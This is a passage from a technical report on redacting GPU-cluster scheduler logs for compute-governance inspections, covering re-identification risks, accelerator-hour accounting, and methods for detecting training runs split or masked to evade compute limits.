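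Rescaling would be a bad choice for an inspection because a limit on training is an absolute number, and an inspector who knew only that one job was twice the size of another could not apply it. It is also weak protection. Reiss and colleagues found that so many tasks used exactly one full processor core that a spike in the data revealed the size of a core, even after they rounded the figures to a fifth of a core. Rescaling also preserves ratios. Deng (2021), in *CPU usage normalization and analysis*, advised a user of the Google data to divide a task's usage by its limit, which cancels out the hidden scaling factor.

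Random noise has similar drawbacks. Reiss and colleagues point out that a reader can average it away across similar tasks. They also considered differential privacy, which adds noise to totals so that no single record has much effect on the result. It keeps the totals roughly right, but a company may regard them as secret. It also obscures individual records, which is almost the opposite of what an inspector needs, because a violation could be a single very large record.

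Times are harder to disguise. Microsoft published the start and end of each attempt to the second. Alibaba shifted its dates by a constant but kept the hour and the day of the week. It also stated that the data came from July and August 2020, so each record has few possible dates. Reiss and colleagues warn that a reader could identify Gmail, despite its encoded name, by matching a burst of failed tasks to the date of a publicised outage. An inspector needs the real times anyway to compare the log with power readings and repair records.

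### What researchers could still measure

One record in Microsoft's published example describes a job that held eight GPUs on machine m47 for 74 seconds, then eight on machine m412 for about 53 hours and 40 minutes. Anyone can calculate from these entries that the job used about 429 accelerator-hours, without knowing who ran it or why.

In *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019) found that the GPUs in use in a Philly cluster were busy only about 52 percent of the time on average, but they had access to Microsoft's internal logs, including messages from the training programs. The study by Hu and colleagues is better evidence for the value of a redacted copy, because they analysed the Philly release from outside Microsoft. They calculated that its jobs used 1.75 GPUs on average and 128 at most, and that failed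 jobs took up more than a third of the GPU time.

They also found that a job's duration depends on how its attempts are counted, a problem an inspector would share. The average Philly job lasted 28,329 seconds if they counted all its attempts together, but 17,398 if they treated each attempt as a separate job. The longest job took about 60 days over three attempts, of which the successful one took about 25. Redaction did not cause this ambiguity, and they could resolve it only because Microsoft had kept the individual attempts.

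For Helios, Hu and colleagues used Slurm's `sacct` command, which the inspector's request also relies on. Their data covers 3.36 million jobs on 6,416 GPUs over six months, and the largest job requested 2,048 GPUs. *Fresco* (McKerracher, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 20.9 million jobs from three academic supercomputers. Even with users and projects encoded, the data showed that jobs shorter than five minutes or longer than six hours failed more often than those in between. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the Google and Alibaba traces to predict which jobs would fail. In the Google trace, 627,000 of 670,000 jobs had usable records.

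These results are good evidence that sizes, durations and outcomes survive redaction. They are much weaker evidence that an inspector could rely on a redacted log, because the companies released the data voluntarily, chose what to include and had no reason to hide a job. Google concealed the size of its fleet by publishing data from one older cluster without unusual hardware, and it left out computers permanently assigned to particular users or purposes. Leaving those computers out was sensible for research on scheduling, but they would be a very good place to hide a training run.

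Even an honest operator can make mistakes in redaction. Before releasing its trace, Google compared it with another internal source and found bugs in its redaction code, some of which outsiders might never have discovered. In Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace*, the job records identify users by code, but the accompanying machine-activity files use the servers' internal network addresses as column headings. An operator should search the whole export for names it has encoded elsewhere.

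### The example record before and after

The table assigns a treatment to each field of the invented Slurm record.

| Field | Treatment | Inspector's interest | Operator's concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobID | Disclose | Links runs; a gap in the numbering may mean a missing record | Shows how many jobs the cluster handles |
| SLUID | Pseudonym | Separates runs with the same job number | Someone could match it to other logs |
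| Restarts | Disclose | Shows how many earlier runs to look for | Very little |
| User | Pseudonym, changed monthly | Links one person's jobs | Identifies an employee |
| Account | Long-lived pseudonym | Adds up a customer's hours | Identifies a customer |
| JobName | Pseudonym | Links jobs resubmitted by hand | Often names a model |
| Partition | Pseudonym | Matches the job to a pool of nodes | May name a customer or purpose |
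| Submit | Coarsen to the day | Shows roughly how long the job waited | Reveals working habits |
| Start | Disclose | Needed for the accounts and power checks | May match a public event |
| End | Disclose | Needed for the accounts and power checks | May match a known outage |
| Elapsed | Disclose | Checks the arithmetic | Adds little to start and end |
| Timelimit | Coarsen to a range | Flags jobs meant to run for a long time | Reveals the planned length of training |
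| ReqTRES | Disclose | Shows whether the job got what it requested | Adds little to the allocation |
| AllocTRES | Disclose nodes and GPUs; withhold processors but commit | Gives the job's size | Processor counts reveal the design of a node |
| NodeList | Pseudonym for each node | Shows whether two jobs claim one machine | Reveals the cluster's layout |
| Exclusive | Disclose | Confirms that the job held whole nodes | Very little |
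| Suspended | Disclose | Prevents double counting | Very little |
| Reservation | Pseudonym, but disclose "none" | Helps explain idle machines | May name a customer |
| State | Disclose | Separates failures from completed runs | Reveals how reliable the cluster is |
| FailedNode | Same pseudonym as in NodeList | Leads to the repair record | Reveals the cluster's layout |
| SubmitLine | Withhold but commit | Can be opened in a dispute | May contain model settings |
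| WorkDir | Withhold but commit | Can be opened in a dispute | Contains the account name |

Any comment fields in the export should get the same treatment as the command line. Twelve fields of the example record change, with invented codes:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SLUID | the run's original code | R-58d0c3b7 |
| User | mlindqvist | U-b40e77d1 |
| Account | cust-017 | C-7f3a91e2 |
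| JobName | nl-pretrain-v3 | J-2c96f05a |
| Partition | train | P-3 |
| Submit | 2026-09-01, 02:00 | 2026-09-01 |
| Timelimit | 12 days | more than 7 days |
| AllocTRES | 512 nodes, 4,096 GPUs, 65,536 processors | 512 nodes, 4,096 GPUs, and a commitment |
| NodeList | node[0513-1024] | 512 codes, starting with N-1407 and N-0032 |
| FailedNode | node0700 | N-1981 |
| SubmitLine | sbatch --nodes=512 pretrain.sh | a commitment |
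| WorkDir | /projects/cust-017/nl-v3 | a commitment |

The other ten fields stay the same. The inspector can still see when job 48213 started, how long it held its 4,096 GPUs and that it ended when a node failed. The record of the second run has the same job number and account code, so the inspector can add the two runs together and attribute all 983,040 accelerator-hours to customer C-7f3a91e2. The job's size and length may be enough for a well-informed inspector to guess what the customer was training.

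## Measuring what a redacted log still reveals

An inspector who knows how many accelerators a job held, and for how long, can estimate how much computation it did and, less reliably, how large a model it trained. The operator can't redact these counts and durations because the inspector needs them for the accounts. But the operator can measure how much they reveal and restrict how the inspector reads them.

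### From job size to model size

Suppose that customer C-7f3a91e2 later runs a larger job on 8,192 accelerators for 20 days. That is 3,932,160 accelerator-hours, exactly a third of the example facility's month. The inventory lists the accelerators as Nvidia H100s, which have an advertised peak of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Assume that the job achieves 40 percent of the peak, a share known as its utilisation. The inspector can then reason as follows:

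1. Twenty days is 1,728,000 seconds, so the total computation C is 8,192 × 1,728,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 5.6 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP).
2. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. With N parameters and D tokens, C = 6ND.
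3. A rule of thumb from 2022 recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N. Then C = 120N², and N is the square root of C/120, which is about 216 billion parameters.

The first step is fairly reliable, and errors in utilisation have a limited effect on the result. The estimate would be 187 billion parameters at 30 percent utilisation and 242 billion at 50 percent.

The third step is much weaker. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model takes less computation to run afterwards. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same computation would produce a model of about 68 billion parameters. Many recent models also use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. N then counts only the parameters active for each token, so if a tenth are active, an N of 216 billion would mean a model with 2.16 trillion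 parameters in total. The job could also have been a series of experiments, or an existing model generating data, rather than the training of a new model.

Outside information can make this loose estimate more precise. If the customer has said publicly that it trains on 15 trillion tokens, the inspector can divide C by 6D instead of using the rule of thumb, which gives 62 billion parameters. A competitor could also use the accelerator-hours to estimate that the run cost about $7.9 million, assuming $2 per accelerator-hour.

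Measurements of accelerator activity, which the inspector may request for a disputed job, reveal more about a model's design. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, took 60 seconds of utilisation, memory, temperature and power readings from each accelerator and condensed them into 28 numbers that described how the readings varied together. A standard classifier used those numbers to tell 26 neural network designs apart, with 93 percent accuracy when the readings came from the middle of a run and 82 percent when they came from the start. These accuracies may be too high, because one job could supply readings from several accelerators, so near-copies may have appeared in both the training and test data. Even so, a short summary of the measurements may not be safe for an operator to hand over.

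### What coarser numbers protect

The operator could report ranges instead of exact figures, such as "4,096 to 8,192 accelerators" and "10 to 20 days". The computation could then be from 1.4 × 10^24 to 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourfold range. But the estimated number of parameters grows only with the square root of the computation, so it has a twofold range, from 108 billion to 216 billion. The operator would need a hundredfold range in computation to leave a tenfold range in parameters.

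This modest protection greatly limits what the inspector can learn. The same job could have used anything from 983,040 to 3,932,160 accelerator-hours, so the inspector can no longer tell whether it exceeded a threshold of 2,880,000. Putting a boundary between ranges exactly at the threshold would fix this for single jobs, but not for a run split into several. Four jobs that each used between 983,040 and 2,880,000 accelerator-hours could total anything from a third of the facility's accelerator-hours for the month to nearly all of them.

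Noriega-Campero, Rutherford and colleagues (2018) measured a similar tradeoff in mobile phone records. In *Mapping the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Mobile Phone Data for Development*, they asked experts how useful the records would be at different levels of detail. The least useful version gave only a person's municipality and the day. An outsider would have to know 31 data points on average, about half of a person's record in that version, to recover the rest. The researchers recommend combining coarser data with controls on how people share and use it.

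### Recognising a customer

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to identify a cloud company's customers from a redacted scheduler log. The closest evidence comes from location records, which have a similar form, with a series of times and places attached to each code.

Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, attacked a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days. The publisher had replaced the map with a grid of numbered squares and the dates with day numbers. To find the city, the researchers compared the density of the records with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, flipping and rotating the grid in case the publisher had done the same. Nagoya was the best match. To find the dates, they separated working days from non-working days and looked for Japanese public holidays with the same spacing. The only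 start date between 2015 and 2024 that fitted was September 15, 2019. With that start date, a sharp drop in movement on day 27 coincided with Typhoon Hagibis.

Mishra and colleagues also measured how much an outsider would have to know to single out one person. One time and place from someone's record was enough about 13 percent of the time, and two were enough about 97 percent of the time. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) lists studies with similar results for health data, film preferences and spending. But Mishra and colleagues chose not to identify anyone by name, and they drew the "known" points from the dataset itself, so their results assume that the outsider's information is always correct.

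These percentages don't transfer directly to a cluster. A cluster might have 40 customers, so an inspector would have far fewer candidates than 100,000 people, but much less is publicly known about a company's jobs than about where a person lives and works. The most useful clues are probably model releases. If C-7f3a91e2's 20-day job ended six weeks before a company released a model, and the company later published a technical report that mentioned 8,192 accelerators, probably only one code would fit.

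Delaying the inspection until after the release would keep the release date secret. But Reiss and colleagues point out that a company may not acknowledge some products for many years, and by then the records would be long out of date.

An inspector can identify a dominant customer even without dates. If the press has reported that one company rents half of the facility, its code is the one with half of the accelerator-hours, and the inspector can then attribute all the records under that code to the company. Official statisticians face the same problem when publishing industry totals. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) classifies a total as unsafe if only one or two respondents contribute to it, or if any contributor dominates it.

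A published total can let one customer estimate another's use. Suppose an inspection report gives the month's allocated time as 11 million accelerator-hours. The largest customer used 7 million, the second largest 3.5 million and everyone else 0.5 million. The second-largest customer can subtract its own use from the total and conclude that the largest used at most 7.5 million, which is only 7 percent too high.

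Changing the codes between inspections may not prevent an inspector from following a customer. *Where You Are Is Who You Are* (2015) matched users across pairs of datasets, using call records, web histories and location data. It used only a histogram for each user, showing how often the user did each thing but not when, and still identified a large fraction of users. Matching everyone at once worked better than matching one person at a time. A customer that mostly runs eight-accelerator jobs, with one enormous job every few weeks, could be recognised under a new code in the same way. User codes that change monthly therefore offer less protection than they appear to, particularly for people with unusual working patterns.

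### Reliability and layout

Failures and restarts reveal how well a cluster works. Hu and colleagues calculated that failed jobs took up only 9.3 percent of GPU time in Helios, compared with a third or more in Microsoft's Philly. Anyone with both logs could have made this comparison, which is unflattering to Microsoft. It's a poor measure of hardware quality, though, because faulty programs also cause failures and Microsoft's scheduler retried failed jobs automatically.

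Failures that the scheduler attributes to a node are more informative. If the example facility's log contained 30 of them in a month, a rival could calculate that a job using the whole cluster would be interrupted about once a day. An operator could hide this for small jobs by reporting only "completed" or "ended early", but the inspector needs to know why a large job ended to connect its restart with the repair records.

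Lists of nodes can reveal the network's layout even when a random code replaces each node's name. Helios didn't allow training jobs to spread across separate parts of its high-speed network, and its scheduler packed each job into as few nodes as possible. Users chose their own placement for only 0.15 percent of jobs. In a log from such a cluster, a reader could link every pair of nodes that had shared a job. After enough jobs, the linked nodes would form separate groups, each within one part of the network.

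Assigning new node codes every month would limit how much of this a reader could piece together, but the inspector would need a way to track a repair that continued into the next month.

### Four ways to give access

The most revealing fields are often the ones the accounts depend on, so further redaction soon becomes self-defeating. The operator can instead limit what the inspector can do with the records.

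| Access | What the inspector can do | What limits the leak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported file | Run any analysis, and repeat it later | Redaction and legal promises | Nobody can take the file back |
| Supervised reading room | Study every redacted record on site and leave with approved notes | No copying, and limited time | People can remember a job's size and dates |
| Query interface | Ask for totals but not records | Minimum group sizes and a limit on questions | Several totals can together reveal one job |
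| Jointly controlled machine | Run an agreed program on the records | Only agreed answers leave the machine | Both sides have to trust the hardware and program |

An exported file gives the inspector the most freedom, including freedom to try to identify customers. Reiss and colleagues describe an archive of network traffic whose users must promise not to undo its privacy protections. Such a promise might restrain a commercial auditor but would do little to stop an intelligence agency that obtained a copy.

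In a reading room, the inspector can still add up accelerator-hours and look for large jobs, but would find it much harder to compare thousands of records with outside data or last year's log. The reading room does little to protect information about the largest jobs, since the inspector can easily remember one size and two dates. The inspector also has to trust the computer that displays the records, so the two sides would need to agree on who supplies it.

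A query interface can reveal redacted information when its answers are compared. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of two tables, one counting people aged 15 to 19 and the other people aged 15 to 18. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of 19-year-olds. At the example facility, an inspector could ask for the total allocated to all customers, then for the total excluding C-7f3a91e2, and subtract to find that customer's allocation. Daily totals could be enough even without customer codes. If the total rose by 196,608 accelerator-hours from one day to the next, the inspector might guess that a job with 8,192 accelerators had started.

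Someone with a large set of totals can also attempt reconstruction, which means working backwards to find individual records that would produce those totals. According to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, the US Census Bureau carried out this kind of attack on its own 2010 data. Checking the operator's arithmetic is also harder when the operator runs the interface and the inspector sees only totals, not the records behind them.

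A machine that both sides control could avoid much of this. The operator would load the records, a program that both sides had examined would do the accounting, and only the results would leave the machine. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both parties can physically secure, and list building them among the remaining tasks. Those clusters would have to analyse AI workloads. A machine for analysing logs could be much simpler, since a log with 100,000 records would fit on a laptop, but the two sides would still have to agree on where the machine came from and who had handled it.

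*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each workload. An operator could combine a month's receipts into a single statement, for example that a set of chips did no AI work that month. This would reveal almost nothing else, but it requires hardware that can identify AI work, which a scheduler cannot. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, might eventually offer similar secrecy without a shared machine.

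For a first inspection, a supervised reading room seems the best compromise. It requires no new technology, and it lets the inspector investigate an odd record that a total would hide.

### Why random noise doesn't suit the accounts

Differential privacy, the method of adding noise to totals, has a precise definition. Suppose that x and x′ are two logs that are identical except that one contains an extra job. A method M of answering questions is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

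Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with x and x′ swapped. When ε (epsilon) is small, every answer is almost as likely with the job as without it, so the answer reveals little about whether the job took place. A common method is to add noise with an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one job could change the total.

That works well for small jobs. If each job is limited to eight accelerators for one day, Δ is 192 accelerator-hours. With ε = 1, the noise has an average magnitude of 192 accelerator-hours, which is negligible against a monthly total of 11.8 million.

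If the largest possible job is the 20-day run, Δ is 3,932,160, so the noise averages a third of the facility's month and exceeds the threshold for a violation. Reducing the noise to 1 percent of the month would require an ε of about 33. An answer could then be 300 trillion times as likely under one log as under the other, which is no meaningful protection.

Noise also makes it harder to check for missing records. Allocated, idle and out-of-service time should add up to the facility's capacity. If the operator adds separate noise to each figure, they won't, and the inspector can't tell whether the discrepancy comes from noise or a missing record. The operator could adjust the noisy figures until they added up, but then the matching total would not be evidence that the records were complete. Unless the inspector can check how the operator drew the noise, a dishonest operator could also choose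 convenient values instead of random ones.

The total ε is a privacy budget shared by all the questions asked, so if ten questions split it equally, each answer needs ten times as much noise as the answer to a single question would. Reiss and colleagues add that it's hard to set the budget when nobody knows how many records it would take to hide one person's activity. The same problem arises with a customer who has hundreds of jobs.

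In the location study, Mishra and colleagues applied a form of differential privacy designed for locations, with a radius of one kilometre, and could still identify the city as Nagoya. Across the methods they tried, settings strong enough to protect people badly distorted the data. Adding noise may be suitable for public statistics about small jobs, but the inspector's accounts must be exact.

### A leakage test before the inspectors arrive

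The operator should test the redacted copy while there is still time to change it. The following procedure adapts measures from the privacy studies to a scheduler log, but it is untested.

1. Write down the secrets and set a pass mark for each. For example, testers should not be able to name any customer that used less than a fifth of the facility's time, or estimate the size of any unreleased model to within a factor of two.
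2. Choose testers who have never seen the original log or the key. Give them the redacted copy and whatever a rival or a foreign government could collect, such as press releases, technical reports and outage notices. Let one tester play a customer who knows its own jobs.
3. Have someone with the original log draw one fact about each customer at random, such as "a job with 4,000 to 9,000 accelerators started in the first week of September". Count the account codes that fit. Repeat with two facts and then three, and record how often only one code fits.
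4. Encode two successive months with different keys, and ask the testers to match the customers by the sizes and durations of their jobs. With 40 customers, random matching would get one right on average. If the testers got 30 right, changing the codes would protect very few customers.
5. Ask the testers to estimate model sizes from the largest jobs and to group the nodes by the jobs they shared. Compare the results with the real models and the network plan.
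6. Check each total that will leave the site for dominant customers, and look for pairs of totals that differ by one customer or one job.
7. Change the fields that failed, then repeat the test and the inspector's accounts. A change that protects a customer but hides a job above the threshold is no solution.

Some failures can't be fixed. For example, no code can disguise a customer that uses half the facility, so the operator may have to ask that customer for permission. The Government Analysis Function describes a comparable rule in the UK's Statistics of Trade Act, which forbids tables that disclose information about an individual business unless the business consents in writing. The operator could include this consent in its contracts with large customers.

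A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because real inspectors may know things that the testers don't. A pass can also become outdated if, a year later, a customer publishes a technical report that identifies its job in an exported file. By then the operator can no longer redact the inspector's copy.

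## Accounting for accelerator-hours and finding large jobs

Once the inspector has the redacted log, they can start accounting for every accelerator-hour the facility could have supplied during the month. The inspector tries to assign each hour to a category, and the hours that fit none could include a hidden training run.

### The account

The account is a single equation:

accelerators × hours = allocated + idle + out of service + residual

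Allocated hours come from the job records, and out-of-service hours come from the outage and repair records. Idle hours are harder to establish because the job records have no entry for an accelerator that isn't running a job. If the inspector counts every hour without a job as idle, the residual will always be zero, even if the operator removed nodes from the scheduler and trained a model on them. Idle hours therefore need separate evidence, such as a power reading too low for real work, and hours without that evidence belong in the residual.

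For the example facility, the inspector would work through September in this order:

1. Take the capacity from the inventory. A node that joined during the month counts only from the day it joined.
2. Cut each job record to the period. A job that ran from August 30 to September 3 counts only from midnight on September 1.
3. Multiply each job's accelerators by its hours, subtract any time that Slurm suspended it, and check that no node's code appears in two whole-node jobs at once.
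4. Count a node as out of service if an outage and a repair record both cover the period.
5. Divide the remaining hours into idle time that the operator can support with evidence and the residual.

The result might look like this, with invented figures and rounded shares:

| Entry | Accelerator-hours | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| One job on 8,192 accelerators for 20 days | 3,932,160 | 33.3% |
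| Job 48213, both runs | 983,040 | 8.3% |
| One inference service on 256 to 1,024 accelerators | 460,800 | 3.9% |
| All other jobs | 4,824,000 | 40.9% |
| Total allocated | 10,200,000 | 86.5% |
| Idle | 947,674 | 8.0% |
| Out of service | 294,912 | 2.5% |
| Residual | 353,894 | 3.0% |
| Capacity | 11,796,480 | 100% |

Suppose the residual has three sources. The inventory lists 48 nodes that belonged to no scheduler for 27 days, which accounts for 248,832 accelerator-hours. Outages without a matching repair record add 61,440, and short unexplained gaps on many nodes add the last 43,622.

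The 48 nodes are by far the most worrying, because 384 accelerators all free for four weeks make a usable training cluster. The short gaps are nearly useless to a cheat, since a training job that had to change nodes every few minutes would spend most of its time saving and reloading. The inspector should therefore note where and when the residual hours fell, as well as how many there were. The node codes in the redacted log are enough for this.

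The inspector can also check the idle hours against the queue. If nodes stood empty while a job that would have fitted them was waiting, the operator should be able to explain why. For example, the scheduler may have been holding nodes back until it had 512 for a large job. Redaction makes this check less sensitive, because the operator rounded the submission times to the day and the inspector can be sure that a job was waiting only if its user submitted it on an earlier day.

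### From hours to computation

Rules on training usually set limits in FLOP, so the inspector has to convert:

computation = peak rate × utilisation × time × accelerators

One accelerator-hour on the example facility's H100s is about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation and 3.6 × 10^18 at the theoretical peak.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists several training-compute thresholds. The lowest, 10^24 FLOP, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty that would ban larger training runs. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

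The 3 percent residual comes to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month at 40 percent utilisation and 1.3 × 10^24 at the peak. The table shows how long an operator would need to reach each limit if it used every residual hour for one hidden run.

| Limit | Accelerator-hours needed at 40% | Months of residual at 40% | Months of residual at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 702,000 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7.02 million | 20 | 8 |
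| 10^26 FLOP | 70.2 million | 198 | 79 |

No training run reaches the theoretical peak, so the last column is a worst case. Baker and colleagues write that training commonly achieves about 50 percent of that peak, which would shorten the 20 months to 16.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that a developer will want to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. They regard a delay to three years or more as "effectively safe", because other models would have overtaken the hidden one by then. By that standard, 20 months is too short to be reassuring, and a 3 percent residual is too big. Spreading 10^25 FLOP over three years takes about 267 accelerators at 40 percent utilisation, or 1.6 percent of the example facility. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the residual would have to be under 0.2 percent, which is fewer than four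 nodes out of 2,048, and no operator is likely to keep records that precise.

The hidden run could also finish sooner than the table shows. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic roughly doubles an H100's peak throughput, which would cut the 20 months to 10 at the same utilisation. Residuals also add up across facilities. An operator with ten facilities like this one, each with a 3 percent residual, could reach 10^25 FLOP in two months if it could get them to work together on one run. The inspector should therefore set one allowance for all of an operator's facilities rather than one per facility.

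A residual too small to train a new frontier model may be more than enough to improve an existing one. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s, designed to continue training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this training would take 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 88,000 accelerator-hours at 40 percent utilisation. Four such projects would fit into one month's residual. According to Rahman, the proposed treaty would also ban fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. An account with a 3 percent residual could not show compliance with that ban even for one month.

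An unexplained 3 percent is not proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector respond to ambiguous findings in stages. The inspector would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious part of the facility more intensively, and might then use methods more intrusive than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. They also raise the possibility of partial penalties, which would deter an operator from committing a serious violation through many ambiguous ones.

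### Spare capacity inside declared jobs

Hidden computation doesn't have to be in the residual, because a declared job may hold more accelerator-hours than its work requires. Baker and colleagues propose a stricter account, in which the inspector credits the operator only with the hours that an efficient version of the declared work would have needed:

hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × achievable utilisation)

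Suppose the operator declares that the 20-day job performed 5.6 × 10^24 operations, which is what it would have done at 40 percent utilisation. If the inspector believes that 50 percent was achievable, the formula accounts for only 3,145,728 of the job's accelerator-hours. The remaining 786,432 are more than twice the whole residual.

However, an honest but inefficient operator would fail this test. Utilisation ranges from under 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and how well the engineers have matched the two. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on the utilisation that similar jobs have achieved, and helping operators to reach that level, possibly with compensation. The inspector would also need a verified figure for the declared operations, which a scheduler log doesn't contain.

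Another trick depends on how the operator describes the work. Even with power readings, an inspector may be able to say only that an accelerator did a certain number of operations if it was training and a different number if it was running a finished model. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers:

| | Workload A | Workload B |
|---|---|---|
| First server | 100 operations | 200 operations |
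| Second server | 200 operations | 100 operations |

The operator runs B on the first server and A on the second, for a total of 400 operations. It then declares A on the first and B on the second, for a total of 200. The measurements are consistent with both assignments, so the operator can leave half of the computation unreported.

Their remedy is to require roughly efficient declarations. The inspector can point out that swapping the two workloads would have produced 200 operations of each instead of 100, and ask why the operator didn't do it. An honest operator would normally have made the swap to save money. With only a redacted log, the inspector has much less basis for such a challenge.

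### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald designed their compute provisioning audits for a possible future US export rule, under which a foreign cloud company that buys American chips could supply only a limited amount of computation to customers outside the United States. Each audit has four steps:

1. The provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for each customer, along with measurements of utilisation or power where it has them.
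2. It calculates each customer's computation with the formula above. If it has no measurement of utilisation, it can assume a default value or estimate one from power use.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports the totals to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors.

To limit the intrusion, they suggest auditing only customers above a certain number of accelerator-hours per quarter in high-risk countries.

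The provider does all the arithmetic in this scheme. An inspector under an AI agreement would want to repeat the second and third steps independently, and could do so from a redacted log because neither step uses the customer's real name. The default utilisation is worth negotiating in advance, because with a default of 30 percent, a customer that actually achieved 50 percent could do two-thirds more computation than the report showed.

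Avellar and Grunewald rated the audits using their own judgement, without any tests. "Medium" effectiveness means that the audits would provide meaningful assurance but that a sophisticated actor could evade them. "Novel" means that neither export enforcement nor any other verification system uses them yet. They also call the audits "relatively invasive", a step below "invasive", which covers methods that need sensitive information about a company's operations. A log that lists the size and dates of every job arguably belongs in the stricter category, even with the names removed.

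A customer could stay under a limit by spreading its work over several providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Redaction makes this harder because if each provider makes pseudonyms with its own secret key, the same customer has a different code in every log, and nobody can add up its hours. The providers could share one key, but then each could work out the names of the others' customers by testing guesses. It might be better for a central body to check each large customer's identity once and issue a random number for every provider to use. That body would know who the customers were but would not need to see their jobs.

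### Splitting a run to stay under a limit

A job can be split across several records without any intent to evade the treaty's limit. The two runs of job 48213 performed about 5.9 × 10^23 and 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Each was below the limit of 10^24, but together they performed 1.4 × 10^24. An inspector who checked each record separately would miss this breach, which happened only because a node failed.

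Seferis and Fist call deliberate splitting "compute structuring", after the practice of dividing a large payment into smaller ones to avoid reports to the authorities. They describe three kinds:

- Sequential workloads: the developer trains for a while, saves the partly trained model, and continues in a new job, perhaps under another account or at another provider.
- Disaggregated workloads: several jobs train copies of the model at the same time on different data and periodically combine what they have learned.
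- Masking: the developer disguises training as something else, such as a weather simulation or a service answering users' requests.

Their method assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training, and that these providers know who their customers are and can record each workload's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use. It also assumes that the providers report large workloads to one another or to a central body, and that the developer is in a hurry, as in the 18-month assumption above.

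Detection has two stages. In the first, the provider compares each workload with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and data rate between nodes. A workload counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it to be training. One that exceeds only some counts as "potentially training", and one below all three counts as "non-training". The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal limit to catch a training run split into smaller workloads. For a limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24.

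In the second stage, the provider examines all of a customer's possible training workloads together. It adds up those that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If a combined total or rate exceeds the threshold, the customer goes forward for inspection. Taken literally, the procedure covers every subset of the customer's workloads, and 40 workloads have more than a trillion subsets. For total computation, the provider can skip the subsets if all of the customer's jobs together stay under the threshold, because every subset must then be under it too.

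Seferis and Fist argue that masking can't defeat the first stage, because a developer can add fake activity to a training run but can't remove the computation that training needs. That seems right for total operations, provided that someone measures them or the estimate assumes a high utilisation. The total doesn't distinguish training from an equally large legitimate job, so there are more false alarms. They accept this, arguing that only a few companies can afford frontier training. But for a limit of 10^25 FLOP spread over three years, the threshold would be the output of only 267 accelerators, and as many as 61 customers could use that many at the example facility alone.

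They support the method by reasoning through cases and have not tested it on real logs. They say it would fail if separate jobs could train almost independently, passing very little data between them. They also warn that the thresholds will become outdated, because the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year.

They thought that almost independent training was unlikely at the frontier because the experiments they cite used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. Distributed training has advanced since then. Extrapolating from published experiments, Rahman estimates that a developer could perform the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP within two years on 34 sites of 16 accelerators each, connected by ordinary internet links. One of those sites would appear in the example facility's log as a two-node job among thousands of others. *Hardware-Level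 Governance of AI Compute* is therefore more pessimistic, and warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

### Which signals survive redaction

Redaction does little harm to this method because most of the signals missing from the redacted log were never in the scheduler's records.

| Signal | Available from the redacted log? |
|---|---|
| Which jobs belong to one customer | Yes, through the account code, but only within one operator unless providers share codes |
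| Hardware and duration | Yes |
| Total operations and operations per second | Only as an estimate, because the log has no utilisation |
| The customer's stated purpose | No; the operator would have to supply it separately |
| Data rate between nodes | No; the network's design shows only what was possible |
| Data exchanged between jobs | No; this needs network records |

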